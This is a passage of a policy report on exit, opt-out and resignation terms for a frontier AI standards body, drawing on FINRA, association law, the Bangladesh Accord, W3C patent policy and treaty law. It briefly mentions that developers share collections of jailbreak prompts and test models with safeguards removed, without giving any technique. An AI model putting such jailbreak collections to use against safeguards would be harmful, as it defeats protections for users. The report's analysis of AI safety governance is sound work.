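Under a comply-or-explain rule, a member that rejects a change has to justify its departure as well as disclose it. Since the 1990s, British listed companies have had to follow the country's corporate governance code, which covers matters such as the independence of directors, or tell shareholders why they have not. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud studied 245 companies for *Corporate Governance in the UK* (2010) and found that compliance rose between 1998 and 2004. But many of the companies that departed from the code gave stock explanations that revealed little about their circumstances.

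Shareholders who dislike a company's explanation can vote against the directors or sell their shares. The public has no such power over an AI developer, so someone else would have to judge the developer's reasons for opting out, perhaps the independent members of the standards body's board. These members could also read details that would be dangerous to publish. For example, if a developer skipped a test because its model would have failed, a full public explanation might help attackers find the model's weakness.

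Extra time is the mildest opt-out, because the member accepts the rule and disputes only the date. The Commission gave signatories of the EU code some time to implement it, particularly its cybersecurity measures. If a company had not implemented everything immediately after signing, the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith. That was reasonable for a code only weeks old, but the Commission did not say when this leniency would end. The AI Act, by contrast, gives providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply.

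The Montreal Protocol also limited extra time to developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed chemicals per person each year. These countries could delay their original cuts by ten years. An AI body could give small developers more time to comply than large ones. It would do better to tie the deadline to a company's next model than to a fixed date, since new models appear so often.

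### Whether opt-outs hollow out a standard

Critics of opt-outs argue that the members who use them are the ones the rule was meant to restrain. A developer that already tests its models thoroughly has no need to refuse a testing rule. If careless developers can refuse it, the rule binds only companies that would have done the testing anyway, while every member benefits from the reputation of having a standard.

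The history of whaling supports the critics up to a point. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling, but its founding treaty let a government opt out by objecting in time. Norway objected, and has hunted whales commercially under that objection since 1993. Japan also objected but withdrew its objection under American pressure. It then hunted whales under a separate exemption for scientific research, and in 2019 it left the organisation and resumed commercial whaling.

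The opt-out preserved Norway's membership and its catch reporting, but Norway and Japan both ended up hunting whales commercially. Japan stayed for three decades after it gave up its objection, which suggests that losing an opt-out doesn't always drive a member away, at least if it can find another way around the rule.

A simple calculation shows when the opt-out is worth having. Suppose p is the probability that a dissenting member would leave if it had no opt-out, and that it would otherwise comply. Let r be the value of its following the disputed rule, and R the value of its following all the others. With an opt-out, the body keeps R. Without one, it can expect (1 − p)(R + r). The opt-out is better when

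pR > (1 − p)r.

If the disputed rule is worth a quarter as much as all the others together, granting an opt-out is better than refusing one when the chance that the member would otherwise leave exceeds 20%. If the rule is worth four times as much as the rest, that chance has to exceed 80%. Opt-outs therefore make sense for minor rules but rarely for central ones. This calculation omits the effect on other members, who may demand the same exemption if one is granted or follow the member out if it is refused.

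Estimating p is difficult because a company that wants an exemption has an incentive to exaggerate how likely it is to leave. The EU code can't settle the question for voluntary bodies, because Meta remained subject to the AI Act after refusing to sign.

### Limits on the right to opt out

The calculation suggests a core of rules that every member must accept. The Montreal Protocol goes furthest by allowing no reservations, so a government can't exclude parts of the treaty when it joins. A small core would be more realistic for frontier AI, because each added rule would make joining less attractive. It might include tests for the gravest dangers, reporting of serious incidents and access for auditors. Without the last two, nobody could check what a dissenting member was doing.

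For rules outside the core, an opt-out should come with published reasons and an expiry date. Without a date, it can outlast the problem that justified it. If opt-outs expire after a year or when the company releases its next major model, whichever comes first, the company has to make its case again with current evidence. The safety rule applies again once an opt-out expires, so a deadlock among the members over renewal leaves the rule in force.

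The company should also lose the right to claim compliance with whatever it refused. The EU applies this principle chapter by chapter, as xAI's position shows. A private body could license its compliance mark the same way and require a company to name the parts it refused wherever it used the mark. Otherwise customers who saw the mark would assume that the company followed the whole standard, and the company might face a deception claim if it encouraged that belief.

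Charters should also specify whether a member can vote on a rule it has opted out of. In the European Union, countries outside the euro can't vote on certain measures that concern only the countries that use it. Without a similar restriction, a developer could opt out of a safety test and then help decide how strict the test is for its competitors.

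## Resigning from a membership

A member that can neither block a change nor opt out of it can still resign. Once its resignation takes effect, it loses its vote, its seats on the board and committees, and its access to whatever the members share, such as warnings about new attacks or the questions in unpublished tests. It must also stop using the body's mark. It can keep following the published standards, and may well do so if its customers ask for them.

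A company that resigns usually can't recover its past contributions. Under the *Swiss Civil Code* (1907), former members have no claim on an association's assets, and BSB Freiburg's *Austritt aus dem Verein*, a guide from a regional sports federation, describes the same rule for Germany. A founder that had paid for a testing laboratory would get nothing back. It would still owe any dues payable before it left and whatever it had agreed to in separate contracts. It would probably also have a duty of confidentiality.

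### The right to leave in association law

The founders' choice of where to incorporate largely determines the law on resignation. Most of the likely jurisdictions guarantee members a right to leave, and they differ mainly in how long a charter can delay a member's departure.

| Law | Operative words | Longest notice | Can a charter remove the right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, mutual benefit corporations | "at any time", subject to "reasonable notice" | Whatever is reasonable | No |
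| California, public benefit corporations | "at any time" | No provision for notice | No |
| Delaware | Apparently none on members' resignation | No stated limit | Unclear |
| Germany, section 39 | "zum Austritt aus dem Verein berechtigt" (entitled to leave the association) | Two years | No |
| Switzerland, article 70 | "a legal right to resign" | Six months, ending with the year | No |
| France, article 4 | "en tout temps" (at any time) | No stated limit, and lawyers may dispute a long one | No |

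In California, whether a body can require notice of resignation depends on the type of non-profit. A business association like the Frontier Model Forum would normally be a mutual benefit corporation, and *Corporations Code section 7340* lets its bylaws require reasonable notice. *Corporations Code section 5340*, which covers public benefit corporations such as charities, doesn't include that provision. A body that incorporated as a charity to look more independent might therefore be unable to enforce a notice period. Under both sections, a member that resigns is still responsible for dues, fees and obligations "arising from contract". If the Forum's three-year funding commitment were a contract under this law, a member that resigned after one year would probably still owe the remaining two years of funding.

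Many American companies incorporate in Delaware, where a nonstock corporation, which has members instead of shareholders, can set its conditions of membership in its certificate of incorporation or its bylaws. A court might still refuse to enforce a certificate that barred resignation altogether, but founders have more freedom to require a long notice period in Delaware than in California.

Germany's civil code, the *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch* (2002), lets a charter postpone a departure to the end of a business year or require up to two years' notice. The right to leave is not among the rules that section 40 of the code lets a charter change. A member with good cause can leave without notice. LSB Sachsen-Anhalt's *Fristloser Vereinsaustritt* reports that lawyers disagree about whether the cause may lie in the member's own circumstances, such as an illness, and that the highest courts have not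 settled the question. An amendment that greatly increased a member's obligations would be a stronger ground because it would come from the association. A long notice period might then fail to delay departures in the kind of dispute for which the founders wanted it. Unless the charter provides otherwise, every member must consent to a change in the association's purpose, so a member who objects can block the change instead of resigning.

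Article 70 of the *Swiss Civil Code* requires the six months' notice to end with the calendar year or the association's administrative period. A member that gives notice on 30 June 2027 can leave on 31 December, but one that gives notice on 1 July has to stay until the end of 2028. An association's articles can't lengthen the wait, but according to Startups.ch's *Exclusion of association members*, they can shorten it, for example by allowing departures at the end of any month.

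Article 4 of France's *Loi du 1er juillet 1901* (1901) seems the most generous to members who want to leave. A member may resign at any time once it has paid any overdue dues and the current year's, "notwithstanding any clause to the contrary". Many French associations require long notice anyway. In *Principe d'adhésion association loi 1901* (2019), a question to the government, National Assembly member Guy Bricout wrote that some charters make a member that gives notice in one year stay until the end of the next. The question lapsed when his term ended in 2022, and the Assembly's record shows no answer. France Olympique's *Glossaire de l'AG* treats notice periods as lawful in principle but adds that a resignation can never depend on the association's approval.

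The French right to leave an association can also override another contract that requires membership. In 2003 France's highest civil court rejected a clause in a shopping-centre lease that obliged the tenant to remain in the local traders' association. A data-sharing contract that required a developer to stay in a French standards body could face the same objection.

### Terms that a charter can add

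A notice period gives the body time to replace the member's dues, and gives the member's staff time to hand over their committee work. During that period, the member may still have a vote, perhaps on amendments that will take effect only after it leaves. The charter could let it vote on the budget for its remaining months but not on those amendments.

The charter should also specify whether a departing member owes dues until its notice expires, until the end of the year or for the whole of a multiyear commitment. Some bodies don't let a resignation take effect until the member has paid. If the two sides dispute the amount, the body could prevent the member from leaving by insisting on the larger figure. Letting the member deposit the disputed sum with a third party and leave would avoid this problem.

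Confidential material is harder to deal with. A typical clause requires the departing company to return or delete it, and a senior officer to certify that the company has done so. This works reasonably well for documents about a competitor's model, but less well for information about a security flaw, which the company may need to keep to protect its own users. Deleting files also doesn't remove what engineers remember, so the body should probably replace any unpublished test questions that the company's staff have seen.

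A public statement of reasons would help customers tell whether a member left over safety or over fees. In Germany, however, a charter can't make departure depend on giving reasons. Stadt Gerlingen's *Austritt* (2023), a guide approved by the justice ministry of Baden-Württemberg, explains that a charter may require written notice but nothing stricter. The body could still publish the departure date and list any reviews the member left unfinished.

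Without terms for readmission, a company could resign before each difficult review and rejoin afterwards. A charter might make former members wait a year, then submit every model they released in the meantime before they regain their votes.

### FINRA's jurisdiction over former members

A charter also has to deal with investigations that are still open when a member leaves. Stan describes FINRA as the model for the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). FINRA's *By-Laws of the Corporation* let a member resign at any time, but the resignation takes effect only when 30 days have passed since FINRA received it, the member has paid its debts, and no complaint against it is pending. FINRA can waive the 30-day wait. After a membership ends, FINRA also has two years to file a new complaint over conduct that began before the end of the membership.

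Suppose a firm with no debts resigns on 1 March 2027. FINRA files a complaint on 20 March, and the case ends on 30 September. The firm stays a member until then, and FINRA has two more years to file complaints about anything the firm began doing before it left. Without the first complaint, the firm would have left on 31 March. The two-year period matters because FINRA may still be gathering evidence when a firm resigns, and the bylaws delay a resignation only for a pending "complaint or action".

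FINRA keeps jurisdiction over former employees for two years too. During that time it can also act against those who refuse to provide information it requests. The matching section on firms does not mention such refusals. An AI body should state that a former member must keep its records and answer questions, because without the underlying data nobody can tell whether a company falsified an old test result.

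Delaying a member's resignation carries more legal risk than keeping jurisdiction over the member afterward. FINRA, a Delaware corporation, delays a resignation while a case against the member is pending. A German body that copied this rule could not hold a member for more than two years, however long the case lasted, and a French court might disregard the rule altogether. A body in either country would do better to let the member leave and keep jurisdiction over it only under the rules that applied while it belonged.

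A voluntary body's power over a former member would come mainly from what the member agreed to when it joined, unlike that of FINRA, which most brokerage firms have to join. The body could publish a finding, claim a sum set in the charter or refuse readmission, but it could not bar the company from selling AI models.

### Expulsion, suspension and lapse

In an expulsion, the body ends the membership against the member's wishes. A suspended company remains a member but temporarily loses some or all of its rights. A membership lapses when its term runs out or, under some charters, when the member stops paying.

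Expulsion requires the most procedure because it can damage a company's reputation. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Article 6* requires expulsions and suspensions to be "fair and reasonable" and in good faith. In Germany, according to Stadt Gerlingen, a charter must define in advance the misconduct, the penalties and who imposes them, and the member must have a chance to respond. By contrast, the *Swiss Civil Code* lets an association's articles permit expulsion without reasons, though Startups.ch notes an exception for important professional and economic organisations. A body that included most frontier developers might well fall under that exception.

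The validity of an expulsion can also depend on who votes. In a case before Vice Chancellor Fioravanti of Delaware's Court of Chancery, a family's nonstock corporation claimed to have ended one sibling's membership. The sibling argued that, two months before the vote, the members had already replaced most of the people who voted to remove him. A developer could make the same argument if a standards body expelled it soon after a contested board election.

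A member facing expulsion might resign first to describe its departure as voluntary. FINRA's rule on pending complaints makes this harder. FINRA must also keep a public membership roll that records when each terminated membership ended, but its bylaws do not require it to list the reason.

A firm can sometimes leave sooner by letting its membership lapse. FINRA may cancel the membership of a firm in arrears after 15 days' written notice, half the minimum wait for a resignation. A firm that stops paying its dues may still face a complaint, because FINRA can choose not to cancel the membership, and the two-year period for new complaints applies to cancellations as well as resignations. A firm that wants to return must meet the usual qualifications and accept the terms FINRA sets.

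In California, a member can also leave by letting a fixed-term membership expire without renewing it. If a body sold annual memberships, a developer could avoid every clause on resignation this way. To prevent this, the charter would have to apply the same duties to expiry as to resignation.

### A resignation on the day before a review

Suppose a standards body is due to start reviewing a developer's new model on 15 June 2027, and the developer resigns on 14 June.

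If the charter allows immediate exit, the developer is no longer a member on 15 June and has no duty under the charter to hand over the model. The developer can release the model that week unless a law or contract prevents it, but cannot claim that the body reviewed it. The body can do little except publish the date of the resignation. It has a better case if the developer had already missed an earlier deadline, such as a 1 June deadline for submitting its own test results, because that breach came before the resignation. The D.C. Council's *Code of the District of Columbia* also preserves "commitments made prior to resignation", so a body incorporated in Washington might argue that scheduling the review was itself a commitment.

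Under a charter that requires 90 days' notice and completion of open reviews, the developer remains a member until at least 12 September. It must hand over the model on 15 June as planned. It leaves on 12 September if the reviewers finish in July, but stays longer if they find a problem and need until October to check the fix. The charter should limit this extension, perhaps to six months from the date of resignation, so that the body cannot keep a member by never finishing a review.

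The notice period only helps against late resignations. A developer that gave notice on 16 March would leave on 14 June, the day before the review, and would have to complete the review only if it already counted as open. The charter therefore has to define when a review opens. It could use the date the developer starts the model's final training run, which is harder to manipulate than the date testing begins. Even without such a definition, a developer that has to decide in March knows less about how its model will perform, so it is less likely to leave to avoid a bad result.

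The effect of a resignation could also depend on who tests the models. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that some members of SAFA's working group want SAFA to do the testing itself, because they think the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lacks the resources to do it thoroughly. If SAFA tested models under its charter, an immediate resignation could end its access to the departing member's model. An outside laboratory might be able to continue testing under its own contract.

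A duty to complete the review doesn't stop a release. The developer could hand over the model on 15 June, put it on sale the next day and leave in September with an unfavourable report. To prevent this, the charter would have to forbid members from releasing a model before its review ends. A developer could still break that rule or refuse to hand over the model, and expelling the developer would only give it the early exit it wanted. The body could sue, but it would struggle to prove damages, since an untested model may cost the body nothing until something goes wrong. The body would probably do better to suspend the developer, keep it as a member and publish the refusal while the notice period runs.

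## Withdrawing from a binding agreement

A company that resigns from a standards body stops being a member, but any separate contract it has signed stays in force. Suppose a developer has promised an outside laboratory access to its models for three years. If it resigns from the body after one year, it still owes the laboratory two more years of access. Withdrawing from the contract would end that obligation, and the developer could still keep its seat and vote in the body, unless the charter makes the contract a condition of membership.

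| | Resigning from a membership | Withdrawing from a private agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | The charter and association law | The signed agreement and contract law |
| Right to leave | The law usually guarantees it | Depends on the agreement's terms |
| Notice | The charter sets it, within legal limits | The agreement sets it, and may allow no early exit at all |
| Duties that survive | Unpaid dues and, under some charters, open investigations | Whatever the survival clause lists, plus liability for earlier breaches |
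| Remedy | Suspension, expulsion, publication or a claim for dues | Damages, and sometimes an order to perform |
| Who can sue | The body, or a member whose rights it has infringed | The other parties, and sometimes outsiders whom the agreement was meant to benefit |

The most important difference between an association's charter and a contract is the right to leave. In most places, association law lets a member leave after a limited wait, whatever the charter provides, but a company that has promised five years of testing under a contract is generally bound for all five. Founders who want a commitment to bind members who later change their minds therefore need a contract as well as a charter, though a charter that every member signs may itself be a contract.

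### When a private agreement binds

A court can enforce an agreement only if it can tell what the parties promised. A judge would struggle to apply a promise of "robust testing", but could easily decide whether a developer gave a named laboratory access to a model 30 days before release.

The parties must also have intended to create legal duties, or at least not have ruled them out. In *Rose and Frank v. Crompton* (1924), two English paper manufacturers and their American distributor had written that their arrangement was not a legal agreement and that they "honourably" pledged themselves to it. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the arrangement did not bind them, but that the orders the manufacturers had accepted under it were ordinary contracts. The "morally binding" White House accord looks much like that arrangement. But if a signatory hires an auditor to carry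 out the accord, that contract will probably be enforceable.

English and American law usually require consideration for a promise to be binding, which means each side must give something in return for the other's promise. An exchange of promises is enough, so developers that promise one another to test their models meet this requirement. A company's pledge to the public usually lacks consideration, although a court may enforce it for someone who reasonably relied on it. German and French law do not require consideration.

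An agreement can be binding without naming a court or an arbitrator, but the parties may then spend months disputing where to sue and which law applies. Arbitration is often the better choice when the parties come from different countries, because the New York Convention of 1958 generally requires courts in more than 170 countries to enforce foreign arbitration awards.

Who signs the agreement matters as much as how it is worded. If only developers sign, each may overlook the others' breaches so that they will overlook its own. The agreement would be more credible if an organization with a reason to enforce it also signed, such as an independent laboratory or a non-profit that represents the public.

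### Fixed terms, early exit and survival

A party to a fixed-term agreement generally has to perform until the term ends, unless a clause lets it leave early or the other side commits a serious breach. An agreement with no end date is often easier to leave. French law prohibits perpetual commitments and lets either side end an open-ended contract by giving notice, and American courts often allow the same. A developer might therefore be able to leave an open-ended testing agreement within months but have to honour a three-year one in full.

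Developers bound for three years will probably ask for ways to leave sooner, because AI can change a lot in that time. The agreement can limit early exit to stated causes, such as a new law on the same subject or a competitor's release of an untested model. If the departing company decides for itself whether a cause has arisen, the list restricts very little, because a company under commercial pressure can usually find fault with a competitor's tests. An arbitrator could instead decide during the notice period, with the company still meeting its obligations until the ruling.

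In a testing agreement, the survival clause would probably cover confidentiality, record keeping and finishing any test under way. Each duty needs its own duration. A security flaw might stay secret until every affected developer has fixed it, while the details of a test for biological weapons risks might have to stay secret indefinitely. The clause should also preserve the dispute procedure, although courts usually treat an arbitration clause as outlasting the contract anyway.

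### Damages and orders to perform

The usual remedy for a breach is damages, a sum meant to put the other side where it would have been if the developer had kept its promise. A testing laboratory could claim the fees it lost when a developer cancelled a test, but the loss of safety has no market price. The parties can agree on a sum in advance, but courts in many countries reduce or reject one that is mainly a punishment.

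A court order to perform the agreement would be more useful than damages. German law treats performance as the ordinary remedy, while English and American courts generally order it only if damages would be inadequate. A safety agreement could probably meet that condition, since money can't replace a missing test result, but a court might still refuse for other reasons.

In *Co-operative Insurance v. Argyll Stores* (1997), the House of Lords refused to order a supermarket company to reopen its store in a Sheffield shopping centre. The company had promised in a long lease to keep the store open, but closed it in 1995 because it was losing money. The judges did not want to rule repeatedly on whether the company was running the store properly, and thought the order could cost the company far more than the closure had cost the landlord. Lord Hoffmann distinguished an order to carry on an activity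 from an order to achieve a result, which a court would only have to check once.

On that reasoning, a judge might order a developer to hand over a specific model by a set date but refuse to order it to cooperate with evaluators for three years. Founders could make an enforcement order more likely by splitting a general duty to cooperate into deliveries with set dates. An order not to release a model until a test ends would also be fairly easy to supervise, but it would have to come within days, so the agreement could provide for an emergency arbitrator.

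### The Bangladesh Accord and the Alliance

Clothing brands have tried binding and less binding versions of the same safety programme side by side. In April 2013, the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people. On 15 May, global brands and trade unions signed a five-year, legally binding agreement to make the country's garment factories safer, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh*. Under the Accord, the brands agreed to pay for independent inspections, make their suppliers repair hazards, and negotiate prices that made the repairs affordable, and they had no general right to leave early.

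The Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights Part II* (2013) reproduces the dispute clause, which required a seven-member steering committee to decide a dispute by majority vote within 21 days of a petition. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration, and the winner could enforce the award in the courts of the losing signatory's home country.

An earlier memorandum had offered much the same terms. *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2013), published two days after the collapse, explained that a company that failed to pay its share under the memorandum could face arbitration enforceable in its home country. The memorandum needed four signatories to take effect, and only two companies had signed. Within weeks of the collapse, dozens had signed the Accord. The disaster evidently did much to make brands willing to be bound, which is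 a discouraging precedent for anyone hoping that AI developers will accept similar terms before a disaster occurs.

Gap, the American clothing company, offered to sign the Accord if the only penalty for a breach was public expulsion, but the unions did not agree. In July 2013 Gap, Walmart and other North American retailers founded the rival Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which also planned to run for five years and inspect factories. The Alliance could pursue a member that did not pay its share, but no union was a party, so workers' representatives could not bring a claim. Labour-rights groups also complained that a company could leave the Alliance early at little cost.

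In 2016 two international union federations used the Accord's arbitration clause against two brands, whose names remained confidential. They claimed that the brands had not made suppliers repair hazards in time or helped to make the repairs affordable. Both brands settled about 18 months later, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for factory repairs. The contract worked, but a similar delay in an AI dispute could give a frontier developer time to release several models.

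The results do not show that the binding version made factories safer. By 2018 the Accord reported that its factories had completed about 85% of the repairs identified in the first inspections. The Alliance reported 93%, across fewer factories. Both programmes cut off suppliers that refused to make repairs, and factory owners probably worried more about losing those orders than about any contract between brands and unions. Unlike the Alliance, the Accord gave unions a claim against a brand that stopped honouring the agreement.

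That claim lasted only for the five-year term, after which each brand could choose whether to sign a successor agreement. The 2021 version was due to run for just over two years and kept the possibility of legal action against retailers, according to The Fashion Law's *As Brands Adopt New Bangladesh Accord*. Short terms let the parties revise an agreement without an amendment vote, but each renewal also lets a reluctant company leave lawfully. An AI body using short terms should open renewal talks many months before expiry, when fewer companies have a particular release at stake.

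### Patent licences that survive departure

Technical standards bodies have long had to deal with members that help write a standard, leave, and then demand royalties from everyone who uses it. Under the W3C's patent policy, members take on a duty to license patents when they join a working group, not when they join the consortium. Participants must license the patents needed to follow the group's specification, unless they exclude particular patents in time. The licences are free and open to non-members, and they last for the life of the patents, even if the company leaves the group or the W3C.

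A company can avoid this burden by leaving within 90 days of the group's first public draft. If the group publishes that draft on 1 March 2027, a company that leaves by 30 May owes no licences for that specification. If it leaves on 10 June, it must license the patents needed for the latest draft published before its departure. It then has 60 days to exclude any patents that became necessary only because of new material in that draft.

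The W3C also limits how far later amendments can extend a former participant's duties. A company's commitment to license an invention generally carries over to a new version of the standard only if that version uses the invention in much the same way and stays close to the group's original remit.

The Joint Development Foundation, which provides ready-made legal agreements for standards projects, uses a similar approach. One of its projects is the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which writes specifications for recording where images and other media come from. A C2PA member can withdraw at any time, and the withdrawal takes effect when the chairperson receives written notice. The member keeps its obligations up to that date but takes on no new ones. Its patent commitments cover drafts as they stood 45 days before the withdrawal. If a company leaves on 15 June, material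 the group added after 1 May creates no new licences, which protects the company against a last-minute addition.

C2PA's steering committee can adopt a new version of the charter by consensus or, failing that, by a three-quarters vote of its active members. The new version takes effect 30 days later. An outvoted member can leave before then, so the delay protects it even without an opt-out. The charter's one-year term renews automatically, but it hardly restrains members, since they can leave on any day. The other members would also gain little by suing a former member, because the charter rules out claims between members for lost profits and indirect losses.

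Patent licences survive a member's withdrawal well because the former member only has to refrain from suing people who use the standard. Access to a model is harder to preserve because someone at the company has to provide it each time. A frontier AI body could use the patent approach for whatever members have already handed over. Each company could, on joining, give the body permanent permission to keep using the tests it contributes and to publish results produced before it leaves.

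### The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's members signed in March 2025 covers model flaws, such as ways around safeguards; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

The Forum calls the agreement voluntary, and its *Progress Update* of February 2026 says it "enables signatories to share" information. That wording suggests that a company may choose what to share, so withdrawing would release it from little obligation to contribute. The firmer duties probably concern how companies use the information they receive. A Forum brief from May 2026, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses, including threat detection,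 model evaluations and safety research. For example, a company may use what it learns to find weaknesses in its own systems, but only for safety and security.

Limits on the use of shared information matter most after a company leaves. The Forum reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. A former signatory would still have these collections and could use them to embarrass a competitor or store them carelessly. Trade secret law might give the other companies some protection, but a survival clause, which would keep the limits in force after withdrawal, would be much safer.

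The Forum has not published the agreement, and its three public accounts do not mention a duration, a notice period, duties that survive withdrawal or a remedy for breach. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) also found the details of the agreement's implementation and use unclear. The Forum describes a "legal and technical architecture" that protects intellectual property and ensures compliance with antitrust law. Companies that set up such protections probably made at least the confidentiality terms binding, though outsiders can't confirm it. The Forum could publish the exit terms without revealing anything about the threats themselves.

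At first, only members could take part in the Forum's information sharing. The Forum now plans a pilot with outside companies, starting with other frontier developers, so a company may soon be able to share information without joining. If the terms allowed it, a member that resigned over fees or policy could keep receiving warnings about new attacks, which would be good for safety because its models would still need protection. The exchange may also be becoming more valuable commercially. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies have used the Forum to share information about attempts to copy their models.

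### How states withdraw from treaties

A treaty with no exit clause is often harder to leave than a contract without one. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state withdraw as the treaty provides or with the consent of all the parties (Article 54). If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 presumes that a state cannot withdraw unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. A state that withdraws under either exception must give at least 12 months' notice. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General took the view that North Korea needed every other party's consent, and it remains a party.

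Under Article 70, a state that withdraws from a treaty no longer has to perform it, but existing rights and obligations remain unless the parties agree otherwise. The statute of the International Criminal Court has a similar rule. The Philippines left the court in March 2019, but in March 2025 its former president Rodrigo Duterte was arrested on the court's warrant over killings committed while the country was a member. FINRA's power over the past conduct of firms that have left is based on the same principle.

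A state may leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It makes this judgement itself, but has to give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain the events. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed that it needed only one more day. Other governments disputed this, and the treaty had no rule on suspended notices. An AI agreement could include such a rule, requiring a company that suspends its notice to start the whole period again.

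### Helfer's case for exit clauses

Governments may accept deeper commitments, and more of them may join an agreement, if they know they can leave when circumstances change. Laurence Helfer, an American scholar of international law, made this argument in *Exiting Treaties* (2005), which treats an exit clause as insurance against an uncertain future. But if leaving is too easy, governments will go as soon as compliance becomes burdensome, and the others will have less reason to rely on them. Withdrawal is fairly common, and Helfer counted more than 1,500 cases from multilateral treaties since 1945.

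The argument also applies to companies. Suppose a developer would gain 10 from an agreement if conditions stay favourable but lose 60 if they turn unfavourable, and the chance of that is 20%. The developer's expected result is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4, so it will not sign. If it could withdraw in unfavourable conditions and lose only 20, the expected result would be 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and it would sign.

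However, part of that benefit of 10 comes from the other companies' promises, which are worth less if they can leave on the same terms. If easier exit for everyone reduced the benefit to 4, the developer's expected result would be 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 20 = −0.8, and it would stay out again. This trade-off underlies Helfer's advice that treaty drafters allow exit but make it burdensome enough that parties don't leave whenever compliance is inconvenient.

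His argument is weaker where a party wants to leave because of the problem the agreement exists to address. A developer is most likely to want to withdraw from a testing agreement when it expects its model to fail, and an exit clause that insured against that event would defeat the agreement's purpose. The clause could instead allow withdrawal after events outside the developer's control, such as a conflicting law or another party's proven breach, but not during a test. The Accord is a partial counterexample to Helfer, since brands accepted a five-year term with no early exit. However, they did so just after a catastrophe and for a programme whose costs they could estimate.

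### Tying funding to model access

The proposal by Nguyen and colleagues, published at the Council on Foreign Relations, applies some of this thinking to AI by pairing multiyear funding with model access. The proposal makes sense only if a company has to keep both promises for the full term, and breaking one leaves the other in force. If the two promises ended together, a company that stopped paying would also escape its duty to provide access, which would make withdrawal easier.

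Multiyear funding would prevent a developer from cutting an evaluator's budget after an unfavourable report, but it does less to secure evaluators' access. A court would readily order a company to pay an overdue instalment, but might not order it to cooperate with evaluators. The body could ask for the money in advance and keep it if the company refused access. The sums would have to be large, because a leading developer could easily give up its share of a budget as small as the Frontier Model Forum's to protect an important release.

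The paper's other recommendations complicate pairing a developer's promise of money with its promise of access. The paper recommends that only non-industry money pay for defining what counts as safe, and it compares companies that fund their own evaluators with the credit-rating system that lost public trust in 2008. Developers would instead pay for shared testing tools, while independent institutions carried out the evaluations. One organisation might therefore receive the money and another the access. The contracts would have to treat a breach of either promise as a breach of both, or a developer could keep paying for the tools while shutting out the evaluators.

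If the agreement covered internal models, a company could no longer end its cooperation simply by not offering its next release. But outsiders often don't know that an internal model exists, so the agreement would also need to require companies to report new models, perhaps whenever a training run passes a certain size. It would also need to require public notice whenever a company refuses access. Evaluators who work inside the company would notice a refusal sooner. *AI #197*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI has agreed to allow some form of embedded evaluators.

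Existing agreements with the US government show that companies will accept broad access to their models. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that let officials test models before and after release, sometimes with safeguards reduced or removed (Digital Policy Alert, *Frontier AI national security testing agreements*, 2026). These agreements built on earlier partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. CIO Dive reports that the updated terms reflect directives from the Secretary of Commerce and President Trump's AI Action Plan. Access that depends on a government's priorities can narrow when those priorities change, which is a reason to also have a long-term contract with an independent evaluator.

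The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could adopt the pairing without waiting for a federal regulator, but no government agency could then step in if a founder stopped providing access. If only the Authority could sue, and its founders (Google, OpenAI and Anthropic) controlled the board, they would decide whether to sue one of their own. The contract could avoid this by letting the independent directors bring a claim on their own, or by giving the testing laboratory its own right to sue.

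## How departures affect the members who remain

When a developer leaves a standards body, the remaining members lose its dues, its test results and part of their reason for joining, so some of them may leave too. How many leave depends mainly on how close each member already was to leaving and on whether a company must be a member to benefit from the body's work.

### How one departure can end a body

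Suppose five developers form a body that provides benefits, such as warnings about new attacks, only to its members. Each developer gains 2 for every member, counting itself, and stays while this total covers its cost of following the rules. Their costs are 4, 5, 7, 9 and 10. With five members, each gains 10, so all five stay, although the developer with a cost of 10 only breaks even.

The body then adopts a stricter test that raises the last developer's cost to 11 and changes nothing for the others. That developer leaves. Each departure reduces the benefit for the members who remain.

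| Members | Benefit to each | Highest cost among them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 11 | The fifth developer leaves |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | The fourth leaves |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | The third leaves |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | The second leaves |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | The first leaves |

The test costs the other four developers nothing, yet the body loses all its members. If the body repealed the test, the developers would not rejoin one at a time. Even if four rejoined together, each would gain only 8, less than the fourth one's cost of 9, so all five would have to return at once.

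An opt-out that held the fifth developer's cost at 10 would prevent the collapse, as long as the developer's membership still counted in full. If the developer shared fewer test results after opting out, its membership might be worth less than 2 to each company. The total would then fall below 10, and the developer would leave anyway. If the opt-out instead cut the developer's cost to 9, its membership could lose half its value and each company would still gain 9, enough to cover every cost.

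The collapse also depends on the fourth developer being so close to leaving. If its cost were 8 instead of 9, only the fifth developer would leave. Before a contested vote, a body's chair therefore needs to know how close each of the two most reluctant members is to leaving.

### When outsiders share the benefits

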